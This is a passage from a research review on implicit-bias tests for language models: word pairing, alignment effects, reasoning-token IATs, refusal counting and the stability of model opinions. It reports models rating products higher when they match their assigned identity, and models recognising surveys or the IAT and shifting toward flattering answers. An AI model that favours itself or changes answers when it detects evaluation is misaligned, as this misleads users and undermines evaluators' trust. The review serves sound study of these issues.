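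An unbiased answer is also hard to define. The formula treats an even mix as neutral. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a 2024 blog post about an early version of the paper, Jessica Hullman points out that people want models to keep many associations with social groups. In her example, a model should probably link yoga more with women than with men, because more women do it. A model may also need to know a stereotype to explain it or describe the past. She was not surprised that researchers could find biased answers, since developers add alignment training to a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and nobody can check every possible prompt. She argues that the size of the effect depends on which prompts researchers choose, and that there is no agreed way to choose them.

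The paper's results support her on this last point. GPT-4's score for Hispanic names was 0.89 in a pilot study and almost exactly 0 in the main study a few months later. For Arab names, it was −1 with one wording of the prompt and between 0.1 and 0.3 with the others. A score of −1 means a perfect reversal in every run, which looks more like a fault in the scoring than a fact about the model.

Bai and colleagues reply that they do not necessarily want a model that shows no bias on their test, since such a model might be unable to detect stereotypes in other people's writing. They recommend the test as a first indication of where to look for discrimination, because nobody can list every decision a model might make. That use is reasonable if someone then tests the decisions. Hullman suggests starting with tasks that people will often give to models, such as ranking job applications, and comparing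 the results with those of people doing the same work without a model.

When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people from all groups equally, its average pairing score fell from 0.40 to 0.24. Making a model reason before it answers can also reduce these scores.

### Race or colour

GPT-4's pairing score was 1.00 for the words "black" and "white" but 0.00 for Black and White people's names. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. It compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 before and after alignment training, using implicit and explicit prompts closely matched in length and wording. The implicit prompts asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words for weapons, guilt or unpleasant things. The explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet".

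| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the negative words | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score near 0 per cent in the first row and 50 per cent in the second. Alignment training had apparently made the model less biased on direct questions and more biased on word pairing. With names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model gave stereotyped answers only 38.5 per cent of the time. When Sun and colleagues told the model that "black" and "white" were colours, the figure was 93.6 per cent, almost the same as when they didn't say what the words meant. They concluded that the aligned model was treating the words as colours, so its training to avoid racism had no effect on its answers.

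They looked for this inside a smaller version of Llama 3. They asked the model whether a blank word referred to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer. They then replaced the model's internal activity at the blank with its activity for "black" or "white" during a pairing task, and measured how the probabilities changed. Their score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". In the aligned model, the score for "black" and "white" was 0.188, almost identical to the 0.189 for prompts openly about colour. For names it was −0.345, which means the model had processed them as racial. Before alignment, the score for "black" and "white" was close to zero.

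If this explanation is right, making the model process the words as racial should reduce the stereotyped pairings. When Sun and colleagues inserted activity recorded from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the model, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Extra training on 431 examples in which the words clearly referred to race reduced them to about 42 per cent, and training only the first 20 of the 32 layers worked as well as training all of them. The model trained only on those 20 layers also agreed with 11.5 per cent of racial stereotypes when asked directly, down from 61.1 per cent before the training.

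That last figure is a problem for the explanation. The large model rejected nearly all the explicit stereotypes, but Sun and colleagues did their internal measurements on the small one, which accepted most of them even after alignment. The small model is therefore a poor example of a model that is careful about race except when it fails to detect it. In the comparison before and after alignment, the unaligned model's results near 50 per cent may partly reflect haphazard answers, because a model without alignment training has not learned to follow instructions reliably. Alignment could have made a weak association look stronger by teaching the model to sort words consistently. The extra training examples had answers about racial inequality, so they may have taught the model caution with such prompts as well as the meaning of "black".

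Still, both teams' results differ between colour words and names, which affects how the highest scores should be interpreted. Fazio holds that people can evaluate the same thing differently depending on how they categorise it. With colour words, the model may be evaluating a colour, and English has many phrases in which black is bad and white is good. Sun and colleagues count the pairing as biased anyway, because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a fair way to judge an answer's effect on a reader, but it does not show what a model associates with Black people. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiments are better evidence of those associations because they did not rely on the word "black".

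### Models that favour themselves

Mahzarin Banaji, who helped to develop the IAT's D score, has used word pairing to test whether models favour themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. In the first, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote either their own name or a competitor's after words such as "peace" and "war". All three tended to write their own name after positive words and the competitor's after negative ones. GPT-4o did so for 90 per cent of the words when the competitor was Claude, where 50 per cent would show no preference.

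Lehr and colleagues ran this experiment through the companies' public websites. When they repeated it through the API, the interface programmers use, GPT-4o's figure fell to 51 per cent. They suspected that the difference came from the system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's text. On the website, ChatGPT's system prompt apparently begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the API has no such line. When asked through the API which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o readily answered Claude 2.0.

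The researchers could therefore assign each model an identity with a single sentence. The figures below are for GPT-4o.

| Identity in the prompt | Words favouring GPT over Claude | Words favouring OpenAI over Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91% | 91% |
| Claude | 0.4% | 8% |

The preference followed the assigned name, whether or not it was the model's real one. It also appeared with Kingo, an invented model about which the tested models could have learned nothing. Preferences among the companies' chief executives changed less. GPT-4o gave Google's Sundar Pichai more of the good words than OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity, but Altman's share was larger when the prompt used the name "ChatGPT".

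Many of the reported effect sizes are enormous, including one of more than 46 standard deviations. Lehr and colleagues divided the average distance from 50 per cent by the variation between runs, which is almost zero when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. The large effect sizes therefore do not mean that the preference is dozens of times stronger than a human one, and the percentages are more informative.

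A model might favour "ChatGPT" because it is playing the role its prompt assigned. Lehr and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. But beginning a text with "You are ChatGPT" may make promotional writing about ChatGPT more probable, and asking for neutrality might not change that. Their other test is stronger evidence because it assigned the models no identity, and both models still paired good words with words like "me" rather than words like "not me".

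These results suggest that the models have a fairly stable association between "me" and "good", but their evaluation of "ChatGPT" depends on the prompt. Models learn from human text, and people write about themselves favourably, so the association could arise without a self to protect. Lehr and colleagues state that their findings do not imply sentience.

They also tested decisions, because pairings do not always carry over to them. GPT-4o, for instance, strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but does not systematically favour men when choosing people for those jobs. They asked models to rate job applicants who had praised one model and dismissed another, and products that used one model or its competitor. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model rated the option that matched its assigned identity significantly higher. In one case, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital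 on a seven-point scale. When its prompt identified it as ChatGPT, it gave the GPT version 4.77 and the Gemini version 4.61. When its prompt identified it as Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 and 5.12.

The differences were mostly less than a quarter of a point, and Gemini sometimes rated its competitor's product higher. But these ratings are better evidence of bias than the decisions in Bai and colleagues' study, because the researchers supplied the descriptions and changed only the details that mattered. A hospital that asks a model to choose between suppliers would have good reason to check the model's system prompt.

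### Other languages and other tasks

In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) translated the pairing test into Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish and ran it on GPT-4. They also translated questions from the benchmark on which GPT-4 had often answered "not enough information". Age had the lowest bias of any category on the benchmark but the highest in word pairing, where it scored above 0.75 in every language and close to 1 in Arabic. In English, GPT-4 showed relatively little bias on the benchmark but a lot in word pairing. In French, it scored below 0.1 on the pairing tests for gender and religion.

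GPT-4 had a low benchmark score for age even though, when the text contained the answer, it made more mistakes in this category than in any other. Those mistakes did not consistently favour the young or the old. The differences between languages are hard to interpret because Liang and Mahmoud used machine translation, which can change a word's connotations. A low score in French may reflect the translated words rather than weaker stereotypes in the French text the model learned from.

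Free association avoids the forced choice, and people can do the same task as a model. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) used a large collection of associations from people, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku that Abramski had helped to assemble a year earlier. They linked each cue word to its responses, with stronger links for more frequent responses. To imitate priming, they gave a word such as "woman" some activation and let it spread. At every step, a word keeps half its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. If "woman" starts with 100 units and its only links are to "mother", with a strength of 30, and "doctor", with a strength of 10, then "mother" receives 37.5 units in the first step and "doctor" receives 12.5.

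By this measure, people had the strongest gender stereotypes and Mistral the weakest. The models were more biased than people on religion, but "Muslim" led to relatively positive words in all three models and to relatively negative ones in the human data. "African" led to more negative words than the other ethnic labels in every network. People showed almost no bias about sexual orientation, while all three models showed some. Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected certain biases, though they did not test this. The method cannot separate dislike of a group from knowledge of its misfortunes, since a link to "poverty" or "war" would count as negative either way.

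Associations may matter most where models already make many decisions, such as which online comments to remove. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, studied harmless comments that models judged toxic, such as "Yes you are", which GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged. Roughly half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive words, so such words explain only part of the problem.

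Wang and colleagues asked the models to imagine who might have written each comment and in what situation, rather than to pair words. They then used vectors to measure whether the imagined scene was closer to a topic, such as politics, than the comment itself was. If the scene was closer for 70 per cent of comments and further away for 30 per cent, the topic's score was 0.4. Debate, conspiracy theories and politics scored higher for comments that a model had wrongly flagged than for comments it had correctly allowed.

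Because an imagined scene is not necessarily the reason for a decision, Wang and colleagues tested the topics directly by adding a short cue about a topic before the comments. The cues changed how often the models wrongly flagged the comments.

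## Reasoning effort, errors and refusals as measures, 2025-2026

The word-pairing tests used the IAT's word lists but did not measure response times. Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer, and the number of tokens in that working may substitute for response time. Several models write more when they have to pair words against a stereotype, much as people take longer to respond. Researchers have also begun to count errors and refusals. All of these counts are hard to interpret, partly because a model may have learned about the IAT from its training text.

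### Tokens instead of milliseconds

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) introduced the Reasoning Model IAT. Each prompt lists the words that stand for two groups and two attributes, such as men's and women's names and words for career and family, and then gives a rule for pairing them. Under the compatible rule, the model must categorize men as related to career and women as related to family. The incompatible rule reverses these pairings. The prompt ends with a single name, such as "Steve", and asks which category it belongs to. The score is the difference in the average number of reasoning tokens the model uses under the two rules.

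A model retains nothing from one prompt to the next, so each prompt has to contain all the information required for the task, and the order of the pairings cannot affect the score as it does in people.

Lee and Lai ran ten tests with the word lists used in Caliskan's work on word vectors. They asked each question in 20 wordings so that the results would not depend on one phrasing. The career test has 16 names, giving 16 × 20 × 2 = 640 prompts, and the ten tests together have 12,920 prompts per model. The table gives average token counts for three of the five models, with the compatible rule first.

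| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects with pleasant/unpleasant | 64, 126 | 196, 259 | 232, 253 |
| Instruments/weapons with pleasant/unpleasant | 59, 143 | 190, 244 | 219, 249 |
| White/Black people's names with pleasant/unpleasant (longest list) | 330, 522 | 222, 230 | 386, 339 |
| Men/women with career/family | 70, 99 | 177, 209 | 280, 213 |
| Men/women with science/arts | 92, 154 | 181, 205 | 230, 183 |
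| Mental/physical illness with temporary/permanent | 94, 94 | 216, 209 | 194, 185 |
| Young/old people's names with pleasant/unpleasant | 88, 131 | 213, 238 | 207, 219 |

OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 per cent more tokens on average under the incompatible rule. The difference was significant in nine of the ten tests, ranging from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller but significant differences in eight tests, from 0.12 to 0.72 standard deviations. Two smaller models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, also used more tokens on most incompatible pairings. Lee and Lai count Qwen's age result as significant, but its standard error (27 tokens) is larger than the effect (23 tokens).

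Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the usual pattern for flowers, instruments and age. In all the race and gender tests it did the reverse, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype.

### Is a token count like a response time?

Unlike people taking an IAT, the models were under no time pressure. Their token counts show how much reasoning they produced with no limit on length, which is closer to measuring how long someone takes on an exam question with no time limit. Lee and Lai acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with a tight limit on tokens.

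The counts for o3-mini are also coarse, because OpenAI's interface reported them only in multiples of 64. Lee and Lai think the interface rounds up, so that 65 tokens would appear as 128. But o3-mini averaged 59 tokens on the compatible instrument prompts, which is possible only if some of the counts were zero. On the career test, the two averages differ by 29 tokens, less than half of one step. Rounding cannot create a difference between two identical sets of counts, and other models showed the same pattern without rounding, but it makes the 53 per cent figure less precise than it looks.

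The explicit rule is a bigger problem, because a model told to put "tulip" under "unpleasant" may write extra text to check whether the instruction is a mistake. It needs to know only which pairing is usual to do this. The largest effect for o3-mini was on instruments and weapons, where the extra text might only reflect an odd request. A neutral rule, such as putting men under "circle" and women under "square", would help to show whether stereotypical pairings reduce token use or unusual instructions increase it.

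### First guesses and second thoughts

Research on overthinking suggests how a conflict could make a model reason for longer. A model overthinks when it continues reasoning after it has reached its answer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, propose that a question triggers a quick guess, and that the model keeps rechecking when its reasoning leads to a different answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 guesses that "strawberry" contains two r's, counts three when it reasons through the word, and then checks again.

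To find out what a model would guess, Dang and colleagues made it skip its reasoning and collected 64 immediate answers to each question. They then split the questions into two halves by how far these guesses were from the model's final answer. In the main results, which cover three models on letter counting, logic and competition mathematics, reasoning was 21 to 43 per cent longer in the half with the larger gap. Within each task, the models took about equally long to reach a first answer whatever the gap, so most of the extra text came after that answer. This is some evidence against the explanation that hard questions cause both bad guesses and long reasoning.

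Two experiments on one of the models support a causal link. When Dang and colleagues deleted the question as soon as the model had reached an answer, the remaining reasoning shrank by 31 to 53 per cent. They also trained the model on false statements about letter counts it had previously guessed well. The model then used 455 tokens on those questions, compared with 356 after training on false statements about other words.

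In the Reasoning Model IAT, a model's immediate guess for "Steve" may be "career" when the rule requires "family". Dang and colleagues did not study social groups, but their method would suit this test. If the explanation is right, reasoning should be longest on the prompts where the model's immediate answers break the rule. Even then, the guess would be evidence only of an association, whatever its source.

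Long reasoning is not a reliable sign of fair reasoning, so the extra tokens may also not reflect a careful effort to overcome a stereotype. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models answer 31,372 benchmark questions, each with two versions of the prompt. A language model, whose labels they had checked against people's, then labelled the roughly 125,000 pieces of reasoning. The label for overthinking, which included going back to the same options more than three times, was the strongest predictor of a stereotyped wrong answer, particularly when the question did not contain enough information to answer it. Stereotyped wrong answers made up only 0.72 per cent of the total, and confusing questions may have caused both the overthinking and the errors.

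### Refusals in opposite directions

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to apply the rule in 21 per cent of Lee and Lai's prompts, gpt-oss-20b in 19 per cent and o3-mini in 6 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 refused once and Qwen never did. Almost all the refusals were in the race tests. The compatible rule accounted for 84 per cent of Claude's refusals, and the incompatible rule for 85 per cent of o3-mini's.

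Lee and Lai find o3-mini's pattern particularly worrying because they think it suppresses information that contradicts stereotypes. That seems too strong, since the incompatible rule requires the model to label White people's names "unpleasant", which is also an insult, and refusing to do so does not necessarily protect a stereotype. The imbalance is still informative, because a model that treated both groups alike should refuse both rules about equally often, as gpt-oss-20b did.

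Refusals also affect the token counts. They are much longer than other answers, so Lee and Lai left them out of the main comparison. But Claude refused nearly four-fifths of the compatible race prompts and only about a seventh of the incompatible ones. Its compatible average therefore comes from the fifth or so of these prompts that it answered, which may have been borderline cases that needed more reasoning. Lee and Lai report that adding the refusals back hardly changed Claude's results. This is puzzling, because adding long answers mainly to the compatible side should have made the reversal larger.

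Missing answers cannot explain the reversal for gender, where Claude refused only 13 of 1,920 prompts. Lee and Lai suggest that Claude's safety training is responsible. The rule that women always belong with family is the one that looks sexist, so Claude might write more about whether to follow it. But their topic analysis found slightly more discussion of bias under the incompatible rules, so the cause remains unknown.

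### Valid answers and correct answers

A researcher who counts errors instead of tokens must decide how to treat refusals. The invented figures below show why the decision matters.

| | Compatible | Incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Valid answers | 95 | 60 |
| Valid answers that follow the rule | 94 | 57 |
| Rule followed, share of all prompts | 94% | 57% |
| Rule followed, share of valid answers | 98.9% | 95.0% |

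The gap is 37 percentage points if refusals count as errors, but only 3.9 points among valid answers, so most of the apparent difficulty comes from refusals.

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, analyse the two things separately. On each trial, a model reads one word and chooses between two pairings, such as "male + career" and "female + family", by answering A or B. A career word calls for whichever pairing contains "career". The first stage estimates the probability that the model gives a valid answer. The second uses only the valid answers and estimates the probability that they are task-consistent, meaning that the model chose the pairing with the word's own category. Both stages use the same type of equation, in which p is the probability in question:

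log[p / (1 − p)] = effects of pairing, model and topic, and of their combinations + effect of the particular word

The word has its own term because a few awkward words could otherwise distort the result. The final score is the difference in task-consistency:

ΔP = P(consistent | valid, compatible) − P(consistent | valid, incompatible)

A positive score means the model made more mistakes with incompatible pairings. Each range in brackets has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, according to the statistical model.

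| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

Only Claude's career result is large enough to matter much, and its range is wide. The study's 960 trials were split across three models, two topics and two pairings, leaving 80 for each combination. A ΔP of 0.086 is equivalent to about seven words in 80, and one of 0.020 to fewer than two. Each word appeared once per pairing. Cohen and Kincaid did not test other wordings of the prompt, although wording had sometimes changed Bai and colleagues' pairing scores a great deal.

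GPT-5 gave 75 valid answers out of 80 (94 per cent) in each of its four blocks, but the first-stage estimate is about 98 per cent. The estimates may describe a typical word, while GPT-5's invalid answers may have come from a few unusual words. Every block had exactly five invalid answers, which could also indicate a formatting fault rather than refusals.

The two-stage method clearly improves on counting refusals as errors, but it cannot recover the missing answers. If a model refuses mainly the prompts it would have got wrong, its valid answers will make it look more accurate than it is. That was not a serious risk here, because nearly all the answers were valid under both pairings, but it would be with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers about race.

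A low error score is also a poor measure of effort. People can take an IAT without mistakes and still be much slower on the incompatible pairing. GPT-5 may also have used more reasoning tokens on that pairing, but Cohen and Kincaid did not report token counts. Recording validity, errors and tokens together would be more useful than recording any one of them alone.

### Switching reasoning on

Apsel and Jones gave models the word association test on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without reasoning. They switched reasoning on and off in Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For OpenAI, they compared GPT-4.1 with the reasoning model o3. The table lists the score without reasoning first. A score of 1 is a perfectly stereotyped answer, and 0 is an even mix.

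| Stereotype | GPT-4.1, o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black"/"White" with guilt/innocence | 1.00, 0.09 | 0.98, 0.16 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Women/men with family/career | 0.99, 0.23 | 1.00, 0.03 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| Women/men with weakness/power | 0.58, 0.03 | 0.70, −0.25 | 0.69, 0.68 |
| "Dark"/"light" with unpleasant/pleasant | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| "Old"/"young" with unpleasant/pleasant | 0.47, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.10 |
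| Average of all 15 | 0.41, 0.13 | 0.59, 0.18 | 0.52, 0.49 |

Apsel and Jones say that reasoning reduced bias by up to 91 per cent, which matches the drop in bias about guilt from GPT-4.1 to o3. Claude's bias about careers fell further, by 97 per cent. The Claude results are better evidence of the effect of reasoning, because GPT-4.1 and o3 also differ in other ways. Gemini's average bias hardly changed, and o3 was more biased about age than GPT-4.1.

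Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 0.46 both with and without prompting to reason, but this result means little. Llama has no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to its prompt. The same prompt told it not to include any additional text in its response, so it had no place to write out the steps.

Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to weaken associations of every kind, because in earlier experiments both people and models had been worse at learning the hidden pattern in strings of letters when they had to reason in words. To see whether this effect explained their results, they ran the test with words such as "restore" and "cause". Most people rate both as neutral, but "restore" tends to appear near good things, like peace, and "cause" near bad ones, like damage. The models tended to pair "restore" and similar words with pleasant words, and reasoning did not reliably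 change this. For the OpenAI models and Claude, the scores were slightly higher with reasoning on.

This comparison suggests that reasoning does not simply erase associations. However, the comparison is small, with four words on each side and one topic against fifteen. The models' own ratings of the two sets of words did not differ significantly, but a test on eight words could detect only a large difference.

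In terms of Fazio's MODE model, reasoning gives a language model something like the opportunity to deliberate. Alignment training may supply something like motivation, because it makes remarks about fairness likely when a prompt concerns race or gender. Nothing in that training would discourage a model from pairing "restore" with "joy", so the MODE model would predict roughly what Apsel and Jones found. Claude's score of −0.25 on power, which favours women, resembles the apparent overcorrection by some students in Fazio's 1995 research.

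The parallel is useful but easy to take too far. Gemini also had the opportunity to deliberate, and one could always attribute its unchanged scores to a lack of motivation. Fazio's group measured motivation with a separate questionnaire, but nobody has an independent measure of it for these models. Another possibility is that a model may process "dark" and "light" as colours, as Sun and colleagues found with "black" and "white", in which case its reasoning would be unlikely to mention race.

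Reasoning can also increase bias. In *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?*, Wu, Nian and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning steps that models wrote on a benchmark about social groups. Steps that contained stereotypes tended to accompany wrong answers and often led to stereotyped ones. The correct response on that benchmark is often that there is not enough information, and a model that keeps reasoning has more chances to reach an unsupported answer. Word-pairing tasks have no correct answer, so a sentence about avoiding stereotypes may be enough to change the result.

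### "Could you be wrong?"

A user can also ask a model to reflect after it has answered. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, gave ChatGPT a version of the word association test with the names Sara and John. It gave Sara all seven family words and John all seven career words, for a score of 1. Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?" ChatGPT answered that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes, which might not be what he wanted, and offered to change the list.

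The question comes from research on human judgment. In an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig, people estimated a fact, considered why their estimate might be wrong, and then estimated again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy far more than averaging two estimates made without that step.

Hills ran each of his examples more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. But he does not report scores for any revised lists, so the experiment shows that ChatGPT can describe the stereotype, but not that the question reduces bias. He also did not ask the question after an answer that had nothing wrong with it. Chat models readily agree that they might be mistaken, so ChatGPT might have apologised for an evenly mixed list as well.

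In its reply, ChatGPT explained that the right pairing depended on criteria the prompt had not specified. This fits the suspicion that models treat the word list in the pairing test as a puzzle and the stereotype as its obvious solution, though a model's account of its own answer is weak evidence about what produced it.

### Models that recognise the test

People who take an IAT often know what it is for, but they still have trouble pressing the keys quickly. A model under no time pressure can use information about the test's purpose to choose its answer. Its training data probably also include the IAT's word lists, which psychologists have published many times.

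Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the IAT in 16 per cent of the answers that Lee and Lai analysed. DeepSeek-R1 named it in seven of nearly 13,000 answers, and the two smaller models never did. OpenAI does not release o3-mini's reasoning, so nobody outside the company can check whether it also named the test.

Lee and Lai doubt that Claude's unusual results came from recognising the IAT, because Claude named the test 1,231 times under incompatible rules and only 441 times under compatible ones. These totals are misleading because Claude refused many of the compatible race prompts. Among the race prompts it answered, it named the IAT in roughly 69 per cent of compatible cases and 47 per cent of incompatible ones. Recognising the test could therefore have contributed to its longer reasoning on compatible race pairings. Recognition cannot explain the gender results, because Claude named the IAT only twice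 in about 1,900 answers to gender prompts.

Models also seem to change their answers to questionnaires when they recognise them. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality survey in batches of different sizes. With 20 questions per prompt instead of one, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, conscientious, agreeable and open, and as less neurotic. Its scores shifted by an average of 1.2 times the standard deviation of human scores. Five questions were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to identify a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time.

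A longer prompt differs from a short one in other ways, so the batches alone do not prove that recognition caused the shift. GPT-4 also gave similarly flattering answers to single questions when told that the questions came from a personality survey, which is better evidence. Rewording every item in the negative roughly halved the shift, so a habit of agreeing with statements may account for some of it.

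Psychologists can make a survey's purpose less obvious, but their methods may not work on models. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues tested one of these methods, the vignette, in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026). Respondents judge a short description of an invented person whose job, gender, religion and other features vary at random, and the researchers work out how much each feature affects the judgments. Because so many features change at once, people are less likely to notice which one the study is about, and they answer more frankly.

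In one task, respondents played a landlord and used a five-point scale to decide whether to invite someone to view a property. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans, while most of the aligned models rated trans women slightly higher. The same models showed familiar stereotypes when answering questions and continuing sentences in two other tests. Weeber and colleagues conclude that a word such as "trans" in the description triggers the favourable answers that developers trained the models to give, so the vignette has the opposite effect on models and people.

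Their results only partly support this. The large version of Llama's score changed as expected, from −0.18 before alignment to 0.05 after. But Mistral favoured trans women by 0.17 points before alignment and by 0.15 after, so alignment training cannot be the whole explanation. The unaligned models also gave many invalid answers, which makes their scores less dependable.

If named groups trigger careful answers, indirect cues should reveal more bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests this with questions that suggest a person's group through characteristics associated with it. When the questions did not contain enough information to answer, all eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) were more biased with indirect cues than with named groups. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell to 0.76, and Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5-mini lost more, because they chose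 an answer when they should have declined to. Their wrong choices followed stereotypes less often than those of the open-weight models, so much of the problem was guessing rather than prejudice.

Newer models still make stereotyped pairings. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, studied an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Moroccan languages, Papiamento and the Surinamese language Sranan. They gave an IAT to 83 Dutch speakers and the word association test to language models. Both groups linked Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, and the link was stronger in larger and newer models. The Dutch speakers also made this link when asked directly, so they were apparently not hiding it. Straattaal developed among the children of migrants and their friends, so a better model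 might score higher simply because it knows more about Dutch.

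## How stable a model's evaluations are, 2023-2026

A chat model will evaluate almost anything if pressed, much as the man in Olson and Fazio's example can come up with an opinion of his office window. A single answer does not show whether the model would answer a slightly different question the same way. Fazio places people's attitudes on a range from no attitude at all to one that becomes active whenever the object appears. Studies of where models' evaluations fall on this range have produced mixed results. Large models often choose consistently between outcomes, but those choices poorly predict how they perform other tasks.

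### Signs of a strong evaluation

A fast answer is the usual sign of a strong attitude in people. Speed is no help with a model, but other signs might replace it. A model with a strong evaluation should give the same answer when the wording changes, and give it a high probability rather than one just above 50 per cent. It should also keep to that answer when a user argues against it, and the evaluation should affect its work on tasks where it is not asked for that evaluation.

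Counterarguments are the hardest of these to interpret. Strong attitudes help people resist persuasion, but developers train chat models to be agreeable, so a model that changes its answer may be deferring to the user, whatever its first answer was.

No single sign is enough to show that a model has an evaluation. For example, a model that gave "yes" a probability of 50 per cent for every wording of a question would be perfectly consistent but have no evaluation.

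### "Thoughts" and "views"

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", each answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, first gave it to ten models without insisting on an answer. Four of the models never chose a valid option, and the most compliant one did so about three-quarters of the time. In nearly all the invalid answers that the researchers examined, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion. These replies look like nonattitudes, although developers also train models to reply this way.

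The researchers then insisted on an answer, and one version of the prompt added that the user would lose their job without one. They tried ten near-identical wordings on GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". It switched between agreeing and disagreeing depending on the wording for 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so for 14.

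The answers changed again when the models wrote opinion pieces instead of choosing an option. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the written pieces, and no proposition moved the other way. Random variation would produce changes in both directions, so the format probably shifted the answers, for example by encouraging the models to agree with multiple-choice statements.

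GPT-3.5 did not contradict itself on the other 39 propositions in the multiple-choice format. Fazio would expect a similar mixture in a person.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. The study used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared the models with people on some of them. Its measure of inconsistency is 0 when answers to related questions are the same and about .46 when they reverse completely. Across questions on the same topic, people averaged .29, Llama 3 averaged .19, and Llama 3 before alignment averaged .12. Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights but about .4 on euthanasia.

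The comparison with people is biased in the models' favour. The researchers counted each person's answer as a definite yes or no, so someone who was almost undecided could get a high inconsistency score by answering yes once and no once. For models, they used probabilities, so a model that moved from 55 per cent "yes" to 45 per cent would score close to 0. The unaligned Llama's low score may partly reflect probabilities that stayed near 50 per cent. Different answers about euthanasia can also be reasonable, since a person may think it is wrong but want it to be legal.

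The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as unstable if even one of ten wordings reversed the answer, while Moore and colleagues averaged the size of the differences. Moore's team also based its conclusion on models larger than the small Mistral.

The layout of a question can change even a large model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the countries in the surveys.

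### One changed sentence, three readings

When a model's answer changes between prompts, its attitude may have changed, the test may have affected the answer, or the model may be evaluating a different object. Fazio used the same three explanations for changed IAT scores.

Maab, Hassan and Haider, in *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (2026), had models label sentences from American news as biased or unbiased, and as left, centre or right. They then changed whom each sentence was about. One sentence calls Black Lives Matter a religious cult opposed to Christianity, and an altered version replaces the name with "the movement". Suppose a model usually labels the original "right" but labels the altered version less consistently. A researcher could test more versions to find out why. The counts below are invented.

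| Version of the prompt | "Right" answers in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 90 |
| Original sentence, run again after all the others | 88 |
| Original sentence, with the three labels listed in reverse order | 85 |
| "BLM" instead of the full name | 89 |
| "The movement" instead of the name | 52 |

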